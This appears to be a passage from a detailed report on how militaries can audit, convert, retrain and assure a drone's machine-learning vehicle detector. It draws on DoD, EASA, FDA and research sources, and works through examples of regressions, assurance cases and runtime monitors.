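An auditor could rebuild the detector, much as they might rebuild ordinary software from its source, by training it again from dataset version 7 with the recorded program and settings. An exact match would show that the records fully account for the weights, and so that the contractor did not add undisclosed pictures or edit the weights by hand.

In its testing manual, 5000.101, the Department of Defense tells testers to allow for training that produces "different models for the same set of training inputs". Some of this variation is deliberate, because developers start from random weights, shuffle the training pictures and often alter them at random, for example by flipping or brightening them. If they record the random seed, they can repeat all of those choices.

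Rounding errors are harder to control because training can magnify them. Suppose one of the detector's units receives a total of 0.0000001 in one run and −0.0000001 in another, only because the computer added the numbers in a different order. Training adjusts the unit's weights in the first run, where the unit is on, but not in the second, where it is off. The two runs start the next step with weights that differ by a full adjustment, and that difference can grow over the hundreds of thousands of steps that may follow.

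To get identical bits by retraining, the contractor would have to repeat every random choice, keep the same software versions and the same type and number of processors, and use only routines that add in a fixed order. PyTorch, the training toolkit, has a setting that restricts it to repeatable routines. But a drone may serve for 20 years, and by then nobody may be making the processors that trained its detector. An army that wants to be able to reproduce the model exactly has to plan for it before training starts.

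Repeating only parts of the training run takes less computing than repeating all of it. The contractor saves the weights at regular intervals, and an auditor loads one saved set, repeats the training up to the next save and compares the results. If the run has 100 such stretches and the contractor cheated in ten of them, an auditor who repeats 20 at random has about a 90 percent chance of including at least one of the ten. The arithmetic must still be repeatable. Otherwise the auditor has to allow for rounding differences, and a dishonest contractor may be able to hide a small change within that allowance. Neither a full nor a partial rebuild would reveal poisoned pictures that were in dataset version 7 from the start.

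Aviation guidance uses "reproducible" more loosely, to mean that repeated training produces models of similar quality, though not necessarily with the same weights. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* calls for evidence that the training process is reproducible, and links this to choosing a type of model whose results don't vary much. It also calls for an analysis of how replaced examples, labeling errors and different random starts affect training.

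A rebuilt detector that scores 93 percent would meet that demand, but it would be weak evidence that the delivered weights came from the declared data. Many different training runs could produce the same score, as with the 50 classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained.

Under the Department of Defense's manual, testers work with the program manager to include access requirements in contracts. The access should cover the developer's computing environment, datasets, trained weights and training methods, in enough detail to evaluate the developer's performance results. The list doesn't include random seeds or the order of the pictures, so a program that wants an exact rebuild should add them.

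### How similar is similar enough?

Official guidance on conversion is milder than people sometimes suggest. Under EASA's objective LM-06, developers need only document any optimization that may affect a model's behavior, such as pruning or quantization, and assess its impact. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that LM-06 requires developers to show that conversion does not degrade the model's behavior, but the stricter wording comes from another objective, IMP-06, under which developers should verify that conversion "has not adversely altered the defined model properties". The Department of Defense's manual says that evaluation "will consider potential effects of AI model compression or conversion", without setting a limit.

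"Adversely" is open to interpretation. In Rane's example, conversion corrected 102 wrong answers and made 114 correct ones wrong. A contractor could say the effect was not adverse because the model's accuracy, the defined property, hardly changed, but a soldier who relied on one of those 114 answers would disagree.

The simplest solution is to run the functional tests on the converted file, using the drone's own processor. EASA does not require developers to assess the differences between platforms if they verify all of the model's properties on the target platform. But the army may need to convert the detector again when it buys a new processor. Repeating every flight test would be expensive, so the army then has to decide what counts as the same model.

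| Standard | How auditors check it | Audit claim it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | Compare hashes | This drone carries the approved file, or the training records fully account for the weights |
| Identical outputs on a fixed test set | Run both versions on the same pictures and compare what they report | The earlier test results apply to this conversion or processor |
| Performance within a tolerance | Compare detection rates, overall and by subgroup | The converted or rebuilt detector still meets its requirement |

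The physical audit should require identical bits, because it checks the claim that one file is a copy of another. That standard is useless for a converted model, because conversion is meant to change the file.

Auditors need to define what counts as identical output. If they compare scores to the last digit, they may reject a harmless change of software, such as the one that altered every raw output but no label. They should normally compare which vehicles the detector reports and allow the boxes to differ by a pixel or so. If the two versions report the same vehicles on 4,000 independent pictures, the army can be 95 percent confident that they would differ on fewer than about 1 in 1,300 pictures of the same kind. A 32-bit conversion may well pass this test, but an 8-bit one probably won't, judging from Rane's results.

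For those, the army needs a tolerance, which should come from the requirement. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) shows how to derive one. The converted model's error can't exceed the original's error plus the difference between the two versions, so the tolerance is the permitted error minus the original's error. In one example, a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, the strictest accuracy requirement allowed a difference of 0.008. A 32-bit version on an avionics processor differed from the original by at most 0.0000007 on the test data, and one 16-bit version by 0.003, so both passed. Another 16-bit version, in a format that keeps fewer digits, differed by 0.02 and failed.

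The same reasoning works for the drone. Suppose conversion never changes a score by more than 0.02. With a threshold of 0.60, the converted detector can lose only vehicles that originally scored between 0.60 and 0.62. If 30 of the 3,720 detected vehicles are in that range, it will still find at least 3,690 of the 4,000, or 92.25 percent. (Conversion may also move the boxes, so engineers need a similar margin for overlap.) This result is uncertain because 0.02 is only the largest change anyone has observed. Engineers can easily look for larger changes by running both versions on a million unlabeled pictures, since comparing the scores doesn't require knowing the right answers.

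If the rule allows each conversion to lose half a point compared with the previous version, five conversions over a drone's service life could lose 2.5 points in total. The contract should therefore require engineers to compare every new version with detector 3.2 as the testers ran it.

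## How should a change board review a retrained model?

Retraining a model, unlike converting it, is meant to change its answers. Suppose the developers respond to the complaints about combine harvesters marked as tanks. They add 2,000 pictures of harvesters to the dataset, retrain the detector and offer the army version 3.3. Its weights file has a new hash and no audit has covered it, so the change board has to decide whether the army's drones should carry it.

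### How a board reviews an ordinary change

The Department of Defense's definition of configuration control gives the steps of a review: identifying a change, documenting it, evaluating its impact, approving it at the right level, incorporating it and verifying it. Under an older standard, *MIL STD- Configuration Control*, the originator of the change, often the contractor, also classifies it as class I or class II before writing the proposal.

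Suppose the army wants the drone's autopilot to turn for home at 25 percent charge instead of 20. The requirement is in a document the government controls, so the change is class I. To analyze the impact, an engineer follows the trace links to the affected code, test and manual, and notes that turning back sooner will shorten the drone's range. The proposal therefore includes a rerun of the battery test and a flight to measure the lost range, and the board decides on that basis.

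Under the Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-61A*, a change proposal doesn't require a complete retest and a new functional audit, "only the verifications specified in the ECP" (the engineering change proposal). These can range from a short analysis of how closely the new design resembles the old one to a test program as long as the original. The originator may attach as much test data as it "feels is necessary".

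Limiting the review in this way makes sense for the autopilot, because few fixes would get made if every new number required a new audit. But it works only if engineers can tell which behavior a change cannot affect. They can see from the code that the battery threshold plays no part in holding the drone level in wind, so they don't retest that. Changes to conventional software sometimes have unexpected effects, for example when two functions share memory or a slow one delays another, so careful teams also rerun a standing set of tests. Even then, engineers can tell from the code where to look for such effects.

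### Why a retraining is never a small change

A contractor could plausibly argue that retraining is only a class II change. Under a performance contract, the government may control the detector's specification but not its design. Detector 3.3 doesn't change the specification, since the army still requires 90 percent. If the government's local representative accepts that classification, the new weights could reach the drones without the board seeing them. The army can prevent this by listing the hash of the tested weights in a document it controls. Any new weights file then requires a class I proposal.

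Impact analysis is harder to repair. Suppose a much simplified detector rates each object from 0 to 1 on how much it seems to have a gun barrel, and again on how much it seems to have tracks. It multiplies the barrel rating by 0.5 and the track rating by 0.4, adds the results, and reports an armored vehicle if the score is at least 0.60. A harvester's long unloading pipe looks like a barrel, so training on more harvesters lowers the barrel weight from 0.5 to 0.4.

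| Object | Barrel | Tracks | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine harvester | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.61, reported | 0.52, ignored |
| Tank in the open | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.86, reported | 0.76, reported |
| Tank under a net | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.65, reported | 0.56, missed |

The new weight corrects the error on the harvester but makes the model miss the tank under the net, although nobody changed anything about nets. An engineer could predict this in the toy example, but not in a detector with millions of weights, all of which may change. The Department of Defense's 2025 test guidebook states in section 3.5.3 that a model's performance changes every time developers retrain it with new data, sometimes a little and sometimes a lot, and that the type and size of the change are not generally predictable. Elsewhere it warns that improving a model's average behavior can make its worst behavior worse.

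Analysis of similarity to the old design, the check in the handbook that takes the least work, is therefore of little use here. Detector 3.3 has the same layout as 3.2, and more than 99 percent of its training pictures were also used to train 3.2. The 50 image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained were even more alike, but they still gave different answers on many pictures.

For a retrained model, the army could reverse the handbook's rule and require the contractor to rerun every stored test unless it can justify leaving one out. Running a detector on stored pictures costs almost nothing, so skipping those tests would save little. Flight tests are expensive, so the board would still have to choose which ones to repeat.

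### Forty lost answers

Suppose engineers run both detectors on the same 1,000 images, each from a separate pass over one vehicle. An answer is right if the detector reports an armored vehicle or ignores any other vehicle. Detector 3.2 gets 950 right and detector 3.3 gets 955. If a proposal gives only these totals, the board sees a small improvement, but many individual answers could have changed.

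| | 3.3 right | 3.3 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **3.2 right** | 910 | 40 |
| **3.2 wrong** | 45 | 5 |

Retraining fixed 45 errors but introduced 40 *regressions*, cases that the earlier version handled correctly and the retrained version gets wrong.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether such a result is evidence that one version is better. It ignores the 915 images on which both versions were right or both were wrong, because those don't favor either version. If the detectors were equally good, each of the other 85 images would be as likely to be a fix as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The statistic compares the actual split with an even one:

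(fixes − losses)² ÷ (fixes + losses) = (45 − 40)² ÷ 85 = 25 ÷ 85 ≈ 0.29

The difference conventionally counts as more than luck only if the test statistic exceeds 3.84. With 85 changed answers, that requires a split of about 52 to 33. Tossing a fair coin 85 times would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed 45 to 40 about two times in three, so the board has no good evidence that detector 3.3 is better overall.

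The same totals, 950 and 955, could also come from five fixes and no losses, which would make the statistic 25 ÷ 5 = 5. The formula is rough for so few changes. An exact calculation gives a probability of about 1 in 16 that luck alone would produce five changes all in the same direction. A board that sees only the totals can't tell the two cases apart.

A high statistic wouldn't settle the matter either. With 100 fixes and 40 losses it would be almost 26, which is overwhelming evidence of a better average, and the army would still have lost 40 answers it used to get right. The board needs to know what they are. Here is one possible breakdown:

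| Error | Fixed | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a harvester or tractor as armored | 33 | 4 |
| Misses an armored vehicle in the open | 7 | 6 |
| Misses an armored vehicle under a net | 3 | 22 |
| Reports an ambulance or bus as armored | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 45 | 40 |

The retraining did what the developers wanted with harvesters, but it also made the detector worse at finding vehicles under nets. McNemar's statistic for that row is 19² ÷ 25 = 14.4, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 6,000 tries. That is convincing even though the table has four rows, any of which could have shown a difference by chance.

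The eight losses and two fixes in the last row could easily be due to chance. But each loss is a picture of an ambulance or a bus that the drone would now report as a target, and an officer should look at all eight before approving the detector. Statistics can show how likely an error is to recur, but somebody has to judge how much harm it would do. The army should rank the kinds of error by severity before anyone sees the results, because a contractor whose detector has made these errors will find reasons to call them minor.

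Regressions can also do more harm than old errors of the same kind, because troops learn when to distrust a detector. If detector 3.2 always missed vehicles behind a certain kind of fence, troops check behind those fences, but they have no habit of checking places where it was reliable.

### Can training prevent regressions?

Machine-learning researchers call a regression a negative flip, and they have tried several ways to reduce the number. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied image classifiers that have to learn new categories, as the drone's detector would if the army wanted it to report rocket launchers too. When they trained a new model in the ordinary way on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it got 9.15 percent of the test images in the old categories wrong after the old model had got them right.

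The first part of the method adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new categories, only during training. The bonus makes those categories easy to predict, so the model has to learn to separate the old ones by a wider margin. The second part, distillation, trains the model to imitate both the old model and a separately trained new one. One version of the method cut the losses to 6.09 percent and left the overall error rate about the same. A second version cut them to 6.02 percent but raised overall error by more than a percentage point. Earlier methods in the same comparison had losses of 7.2 to 9.1 percent.

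A cut of a third is useful, but six images in every hundred is still a lot to lose. The work also suggests that the drone example is pessimistic. If two detectors made unrelated errors, the share of regressions would be the share of images the old one gets right times the share the new one gets wrong. For the drone this is 0.95 × 0.045, or about 43 images in 1,000, which is close to the invented figure of 40. In Ricci and colleagues' ordinary updates, regressions on ImageNet were 43 percent of what unrelated errors would produce, and 52 percent on a second set of images. At similar rates, detector 3.3 would lose about 20 correct answers in 1,000.

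Other researchers build the limit into training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work by Xie and others, who aimed to improve the model while keeping regressions at zero or below a set rate. In practice they replaced the strict limit with a penalty for regressions, so the method doesn't guarantee that the limit is met. Averaging the answers of several models also reduces regressions, but a drone would have to run them all.

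Blending the old and new weights, a proposal that *RAGFlip* (2026) mentions, takes fewer resources. If a weight was 0.46 before retraining and 0.50 after it, an equal blend uses 0.48. This makes sense if the developers started retraining from the old weights. If they started from random weights, the two networks may have their units in a different order, and the averaged network would probably work badly.

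The army could instead keep the old model and use it where the new one is likely to regress. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs of such regressions across six updates of open language models. On one small set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. One new model named the howler monkey as the loudest animal on Earth, although its predecessor had correctly named the blue whale.

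The new model's own confidence was the best warning sign on multiple-choice questions and simple arithmetic. On harder mathematics and programming, measuring how far the two versions disagreed about the likely next words helped more often. No sign worked best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. Sheng and Lu could send risky questions back to the old model as a demonstration. A program that copied the idea would first have to find out which sign works for its own model, and it would need access to the models' internal probabilities, which many commercial vendors don't provide.

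### What the proposal should contain

A change board normally decides whether to approve a change before the contractor makes it, based on a forecast of its effects. This doesn't work for retraining, because nobody can say what detector 3.3 will do until it exists. The board therefore needs to decide first whether to pay for the retraining and later whether to field the result. For the first decision, it can use the preliminary proposal in the Department of Defense's handbook, which lets the government judge whether a change is worth the cost of documenting fully.

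For the second decision, the full proposal for detector 3.3 should include at least the following.

| Item | Why the board needs it |
|---|---|
| The complaint that prompted the retraining, and the result the developers expected | To judge whether the change worked |
| Hashes of the old and new files, and a list of every difference in pictures, settings and tools | To know exactly what it is approving |
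| Scores for both versions on the same images, overall and for each subgroup in the contract | To check the requirement and compare the versions |
| Counts of fixes and losses, with every regression sorted by severity and its picture attached | To see what the army would give up |
| Results on images that the developers have never seen | To catch tuning to the old test set |
| The number of versions the developers trained before choosing this one | To allow for a lucky winner |
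| Tests on the drone's own processor | To cover the effects of conversion |
| Changes that troops will notice, and any new training they need | To avoid misplaced trust |
| The way back to detector 3.2, and the results in the field that would trigger it | To limit the damage if the board is wrong |

Most of this can be automated once the program has set up its test collection. People have to do the severity ranking, but they can rank 40 pictures in an afternoon. If the contractor finds 4,000 regressions in a larger collection, a reviewer can look at all of the severe ones and a random sample of the rest.

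Based on the breakdown above, the board should reject detector 3.3. It could ask the developers to add netted vehicles and ambulances to the next round of training, or to retrain from the old weights. Meanwhile, troops would keep checking harvesters by eye, which is a nuisance but less dangerous than missing tanks.

### Approving changes in advance

A board that meets monthly will struggle to keep up if the developers retrain the model every week. It could approve a range of changes in advance, along with the tests each must pass. The most developed example of this approach comes from medicine.

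The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they are sold, and a significant change to a device normally needs a new submission. Congress created an exception in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its device, and once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer may make the changes it describes without a new submission. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on devices that use AI, a plan has three parts. The first describes the planned modifications. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how updates reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. The device must keep its intended use, and the manufacturer may not release a version that fails the tests.

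A plan for the drone might allow the contractor to retrain the detector on more pictures from the same camera, while keeping the same layout, vehicle classes and reporting threshold. Each version would have to meet the contract's requirement on images held by the government. In every 1,000 answers, it could get wrong no more than 10 that detector 3.2 got right, and none of those could involve ambulances. The board would still review a new camera, a new class of vehicle or a higher altitude in the ordinary way, and it would also review detector 3.3 because of its 40 regressions.

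The effects of retraining are unpredictable, so the board approves in advance a test that the new weights must pass, not the weights themselves. The plan is only as good as its test collection. If the collection has no examples with snow, a version that has become useless in snow will pass, and no board member will have had a chance to ask about it. A full review would miss the same failure if the board read only test scores, though an experienced member might think to ask about snow if winter were approaching.

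Frequent updates also give inadequate versions more chances to pass by luck. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, require fresh images and keep detector 3.2 as the fixed baseline.

The comparison with medicine also has limits, because an enemy adapts to evade a model that has learned to find it, whereas tumors don't adapt to scanners. A plan written in peacetime may therefore exclude changes that the army needs in a war, and the army would then have to use the emergency procedure. For routine retraining in a known domain, though, a plan with a demanding test is probably safer than a busy board that approves its twentieth update of the year with little scrutiny.

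### Who decides when to retrain?

Someone also has to notice when a model needs retraining and decide how large a change must be before the army authorizes the system again. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, checked whether American acquisition rules tell program offices how to do this. They invented two programs, one that combines pictures, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator, and a conventional one that plans fuel-efficient flights. For each, they looked up what the rules required at every point in the planning phase of the Pentagon's main route for buying software.

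The guidance in five areas was rated as explicit, partial or absent. It was explicit on testing the targeting system and partial in the other four areas, which were data, cybersecurity and traceability, lifecycle management, and human oversight. The ordinary rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner.

Retraining comes under lifecycle management, where Lugo and Davis found useful rules on monitoring a model after purchase, on rollback and on the standards a new version must meet before deployment. They didn't find clear triggers, such as how far performance must fall before a program retrains its model or which changes require a new authorization. They warn of "procedural flattening", in which a program office treats a material change to a model as an ordinary software update, as the contractor would by calling detector 3.3 a class II change.

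The finding is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. One analyst with acquisition experience made all the ratings, nobody repeated them, and the programs were hypothetical. The documents Lugo and Davis list date from November 2025 or earlier and don't include the Department of Defense's manual on testing AI. That manual's rules on drift and rollback might have improved the rating a little, although it doesn't set a threshold for retraining either.

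The rating may be generous in another respect. Much of the guidance on updates comes from a White House budget office memorandum on federal AI purchases. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) describes a companion memorandum from that office as covering systems outside national security, and orders a separate policy for national-security systems. A targeting program may therefore have less guidance to rely on than Lugo and Davis assumed.

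They recommend a special route for AI within the software rules, under which each program's support plan would have to state what triggers monitoring, retraining, rollback and re-authorization. For the drone, one line might read: "If checked reports show more than three false alarms per flight hour in any month, the contractor shall propose a correction within two weeks." The figures would be debatable, but without them every office has to invent its own rule or accept the contractor's.

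### Thirty days

Pressure on review increased in January 2026, when the Department of War (2026) issued a memorandum ordering its AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. The department made this a primary criterion for buying models and required officials to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation. The order concerns commercial frontier models, so it wouldn't apply directly to a custom vehicle detector, but both kinds of model change in the same unpredictable way.

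Existing procedures are much slower. According to Courtney, all three services routinely take three to six months or longer to grant an authority to operate, the permission that software needs to run on a military network. The Army requires separate authorizations for office networks and devices in the field. Configuration control adds 94 days in the Air Force's standard process. The waiver board that the January memorandum created may help, but Courtney objects that it deals with obstacles one at a time, after they have caused delay.

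The department's office platform, GenAI.mil, shows how long a first authorization can take. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that officials launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and said other companies' models would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later, on August 31, 2026. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that ChatGPT first went through months of security testing. Later versions from vendors already on the platform may well be authorized faster.

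The argument for a fast review is that delay also causes casualties, because the old model has faults too and stays in service until the review ends. The Department of War argues that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Graham (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that in September the department's top AI officer rejected calls for a slowdown in AI development as "unilateral disarmament".

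Whether to field a retrained model at once or review it first depends on how quickly the army can detect a bad version, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 armored vehicles come into view of its drones each month, and the current detector finds 90 percent of them. A new version has an 80 percent chance of finding 95 percent and a 20 percent chance of finding only 70 percent. Over three months, the expected gain from fielding it at once is 0.8 × 150 = 120 vehicles, and the expected loss is 0.2 × 600 = 120, so skipping a three-month review gains nothing on average. If the army can spot a bad version within a month and return to the old one, the expected loss falls to 40, and fielding the new version at once is better on average. But if a two-day test on stored pictures would expose a bad version, the army can run the test first and get nearly all of the gain with almost none of the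 loss.

The content of a review matters more than its length. An authority to operate is largely a judgment about security, so a model can pass it while giving worse answers than its predecessor. Comparing the two versions takes days if each command already keeps a test collection for its own uses, which leaves time within thirty days for a board to read the severe regressions. A command without a collection can't build one from nothing in that time, so it will have to either miss the deadline or field a model it hasn't checked. It could reasonably let the new model draft travel forms from the first day but not work on target lists until the comparison is done.

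The White House's June 2026 memorandum tells agencies to adopt the most advanced models faster and to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. For a model that runs on a vendor's servers, the second demand amounts to a configuration-control rule, because the vendor could otherwise replace the weights under the same product name. The memorandum doesn't define "materially". Since nobody can tell from the weights whether a change is material, a contract should treat every new version as a modification and require notice of it. It should also require the vendor to keep the previous version running for a fixed period, because the army can't return to a model that the vendor has switched off.

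## What evidence could replace inspection of the design?

A change board can compare detector 3.3 with 3.2, but the first version had no predecessor, and someone had to accept it based on tests that covered only some of the conditions it would meet. For the autopilot, reviewers address the untested conditions by reading the code. For trained models, engineers have proposed several substitutes for reading the code, including tighter control over training, a written argument that the model is acceptable, and a conventional program that can override it.

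### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed one of the most detailed proposals. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA uses the term *learning assurance* for planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model should meet its requirements and work on new inputs.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side, dividing requirements into smaller ones until they can write code, then up the right side, testing first the parts and then the whole. EASA's diagram is a W, because training gets a V of its own. For the drone's detector, the four strokes would be:

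1. *Down.* Engineers turn the army's requirement into requirements for the detector and its data, including the ranges of height, light and camera blur. They collect and label pictures, choose the layout and error formula, and train the model.
2. *Up.* They measure the trained model on separate data. They also try it in bad conditions, on pictures from outside its domain and on inputs designed to fool it.
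3. *Down again.* They convert the model for the drone's processor.
4. *Up again.* They test the converted model on that processor and then in the drone, against the army's requirement.

If the model does badly on the second stroke, the developers return to the data or the training. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set, so the developers may need a new one.

Most of this work consists of data traces, tests and conversion checks that a careful program would include anyway. The W puts them in order and attaches objectives to each step. One objective would give auditors something that tests can't, because it requires developers to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model can do in operation than it did in development.

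### A guarantee too weak to use

One formula that EASA offers for such a limit is

gap < √[(d × ln(2n ÷ d) + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ n]

where n is the number of training pictures and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The remaining quantity, d, measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of examples that models of this type could learn to label in every possible combination. A very flexible model can memorize its training pictures, so its score on them is poor evidence of how it will do on others.

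Suppose the developers train on 300,000 pictures and accept a 5 percent chance of error. For a simple model with a d of 1,000, the gap between the error rates on training pictures and new ones is less than 15 percentage points. With a d of 100,000, the limit is 77 points, so a detector that made no mistakes in training could be wrong on three quarters of new pictures. A network with millions of weights can have a d in the millions. Even with a d of one million, the developers would need about 3.5 billion pictures to lower the limit to 5 points. EASA concedes that for large models such limits are often too loose "without an unreasonable amount of training data".

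In the meantime, it suggests calculating a limit from a large test set, which works however complex the model is. With 4,000 independent test vehicles, a standard formula gives 95 percent confidence that the true miss rate is no more than about two percentage points above the measured one. This limit is useful, but it relies on the same sort of counting that the functional audit already does, and it also holds only if field conditions resemble the test.

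### The draft standard

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is turning learning assurance into an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324. According to slides the two organizations presented in August 2025, the first issue covers only models that are trained on labeled examples before deployment and stay fixed in service. It leaves out information security and human factors. Developers can't use it for functions above level C, meaning those whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. EASA sets the same limit for aircraft and a stricter one for air traffic control software.

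The standard applies to a "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models and the data processing they need, treated as a single unit. This is close to a well-chosen configuration item because it includes the preprocessing settings as well as the weights.

The committee calls its approach performance-based, on the grounds that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A developer must therefore set thresholds for the model and show that it meets them, but doesn't have to explain the weights. This is reasonable if the thresholds cover every kind of error that matters, including misses under nets.

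The standard is late. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. Reports on worked examples and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, are due in mid-2027.

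EASA's own rules are also unfinished. On November 10, 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that they cover systems that assist people or work with them. The comment period closed in March, but by September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also opened a third issue of the concept paper for comment, which adds reinforcement learning, AI built on written rules and logic, and systems that operate with remote human supervision or none.

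An army could borrow these methods, although the AI Act and EU aviation safety law exempt military uses. It would first have to replace the severity scale, because civil levels depend on what a malfunction could do to the aircraft. If the detector reports an ambulance as a tank, the drone is in no danger, so the civil scale might put the detector at the lowest level, even though its mistake could kill the people in the ambulance.

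### An assurance case for the detector

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The Department of Defense's 2025 test guidebook uses the term "assurance package", which could also describe a folder of test reports. An assurance case must also state which claim each report supports and why the claims together are enough.

A short case for the drone might start with this claim: "Detector 3.2 is acceptable for showing operators possible armored vehicles, in daylight and clear weather, from 500 to 1,500 meters up, provided an operator checks every report." The argument is that the claim holds if all four statements below are true. The entries are invented.

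| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds at least 90 percent of vehicles in the agreed mix. | It found 93 percent of 4,000 vehicles on 40 flights, which gives a lower limit of 90.6 percent. | Results from the same flight may be more alike than the testers estimated. |
| The test pictures resemble those the drone will take in use. | Analysts compared them with recent reconnaissance pictures. | All 40 flights took place over one training range. |
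| Every drone carries the tested version. | The hashes match, and so do the outputs on a fixed set of pictures. | A repair may install an older version. |
| Operators reject false alarms. | Twenty operators did so in a trial. | Tired operators may approve reports without looking closely. |

People who write such cases use the term *defeater* for a doubt that could overturn a claim. The doubt about the training range is serious, because networks can learn the ground along with the vehicles, as Shaya's radar experiment showed. The army could test this with ten flights over other ground. If the detector still finds 92 percent of vehicles, the doubt is much weaker. If it finds 75 percent, the second claim is false and the whole case fails, although the first claim is still true.

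The argument needs all four claims to be true, so it is weaker than any one of them. If each claim were 95 percent likely to be true and the claims were independent, the chance that all four are true would be 0.95^4, or about 81 percent. An auditor who reads four convincing reports one at a time may not notice that the combined argument is weaker.

Developers can follow a published method instead of inventing the structure for each product. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published one called AMLAS (*Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*). It divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers carry out listed activities and use the results to fill in a template argument. Bezzecchi and colleagues list AMLAS among the sources that the aviation committee considered for its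 draft standard.

### Do assurance cases persuade too easily?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias. Engineers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, whereas engineers doing a hazard analysis start by looking for ways it could cause harm.

The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Contractors had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case largely as paperwork. They had left more than 40 percent of the identified hazards open.

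Haddon-Cave nevertheless recommended keeping such cases, but shortening them and renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. In 2020, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby responded to the problem of bias with a method called Assurance 2.0, which requires authors to search for defeaters, record them and answer them. The doubts column in the drone's case follows the same idea.

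These replies help, but the contractor can still choose weak doubts. If the drone contractor lists only "the operator may be tired" and answers it with a course for operators, the case looks self-critical but omits any doubt about the training range. The government should pay people outside the program to write some of the doubts, preferably before they see the contractor's list.

Another objection is that nobody has agreed how much evidence is enough. AMLAS sets out what developers should argue, but each project chooses its own pass marks. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a newer method by Schnitzer and others, which turns concerns such as inaccurate labels into testable requirements. The method has no universal metrics for several of the concerns, relies partly on expert judgment and has been tried only on a driverless train. Two contractors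 could therefore submit cases with the same structure, one using 4,000 test vehicles and the other 40.

Evidence thresholds should differ by use, because a detector that helps analysts sort old pictures needs less evidence than one that helps choose targets. This does not justify letting each contractor choose its own thresholds. The army could set them, for example by fixing the sample size and confidence level for each class of use before it invites bids.

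### A monitor that can overrule the model

EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" and may have to deal with the remaining risk in some other way. One way is *runtime assurance*, in which a conventional program monitors the model and takes over when necessary. ASTM F3269 is a standard practice for runtime assurance on aircraft.

Suppose the army replaces part of the drone's handwritten autopilot with a trained flight controller that saves fuel. The army still requires the drone to stay at least 100 meters above the ground. Engineers add a backup controller, which can only level off and climb, and a monitor that selects which controller flies the drone.

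The monitor can't wait until the drone reaches 100 meters, because stopping a descent takes time. The height lost is

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

If the drone descends at 20 meters per second, the switch takes half a second, and the backup can slow the descent by 5 meters per second every second, the drone loses 20 × 0.5 + 400 ÷ 10 = 50 meters. The monitor would have to switch to the backup at 150 meters. At 10 meters per second, the drone loses only 15 meters, so the monitor can wait until 115 meters.

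This assumes that the trained controller holds its speed steady during that half second. Nobody can guarantee that, so engineers must assume it gives the worst command it can. If it could speed up the descent by 5 meters per second every second, the drone would be falling at 22.5 meters per second when the backup took over, and would lose about 61 meters in total. The monitor must then switch at 161 meters, plus a margin for errors in the measured height. Engineers also need a rule for returning control to the trained controller. If the monitor did so at 162 meters, control could switch back and forth every few seconds, so the monitor might wait until the drone is level and above 200 meters.

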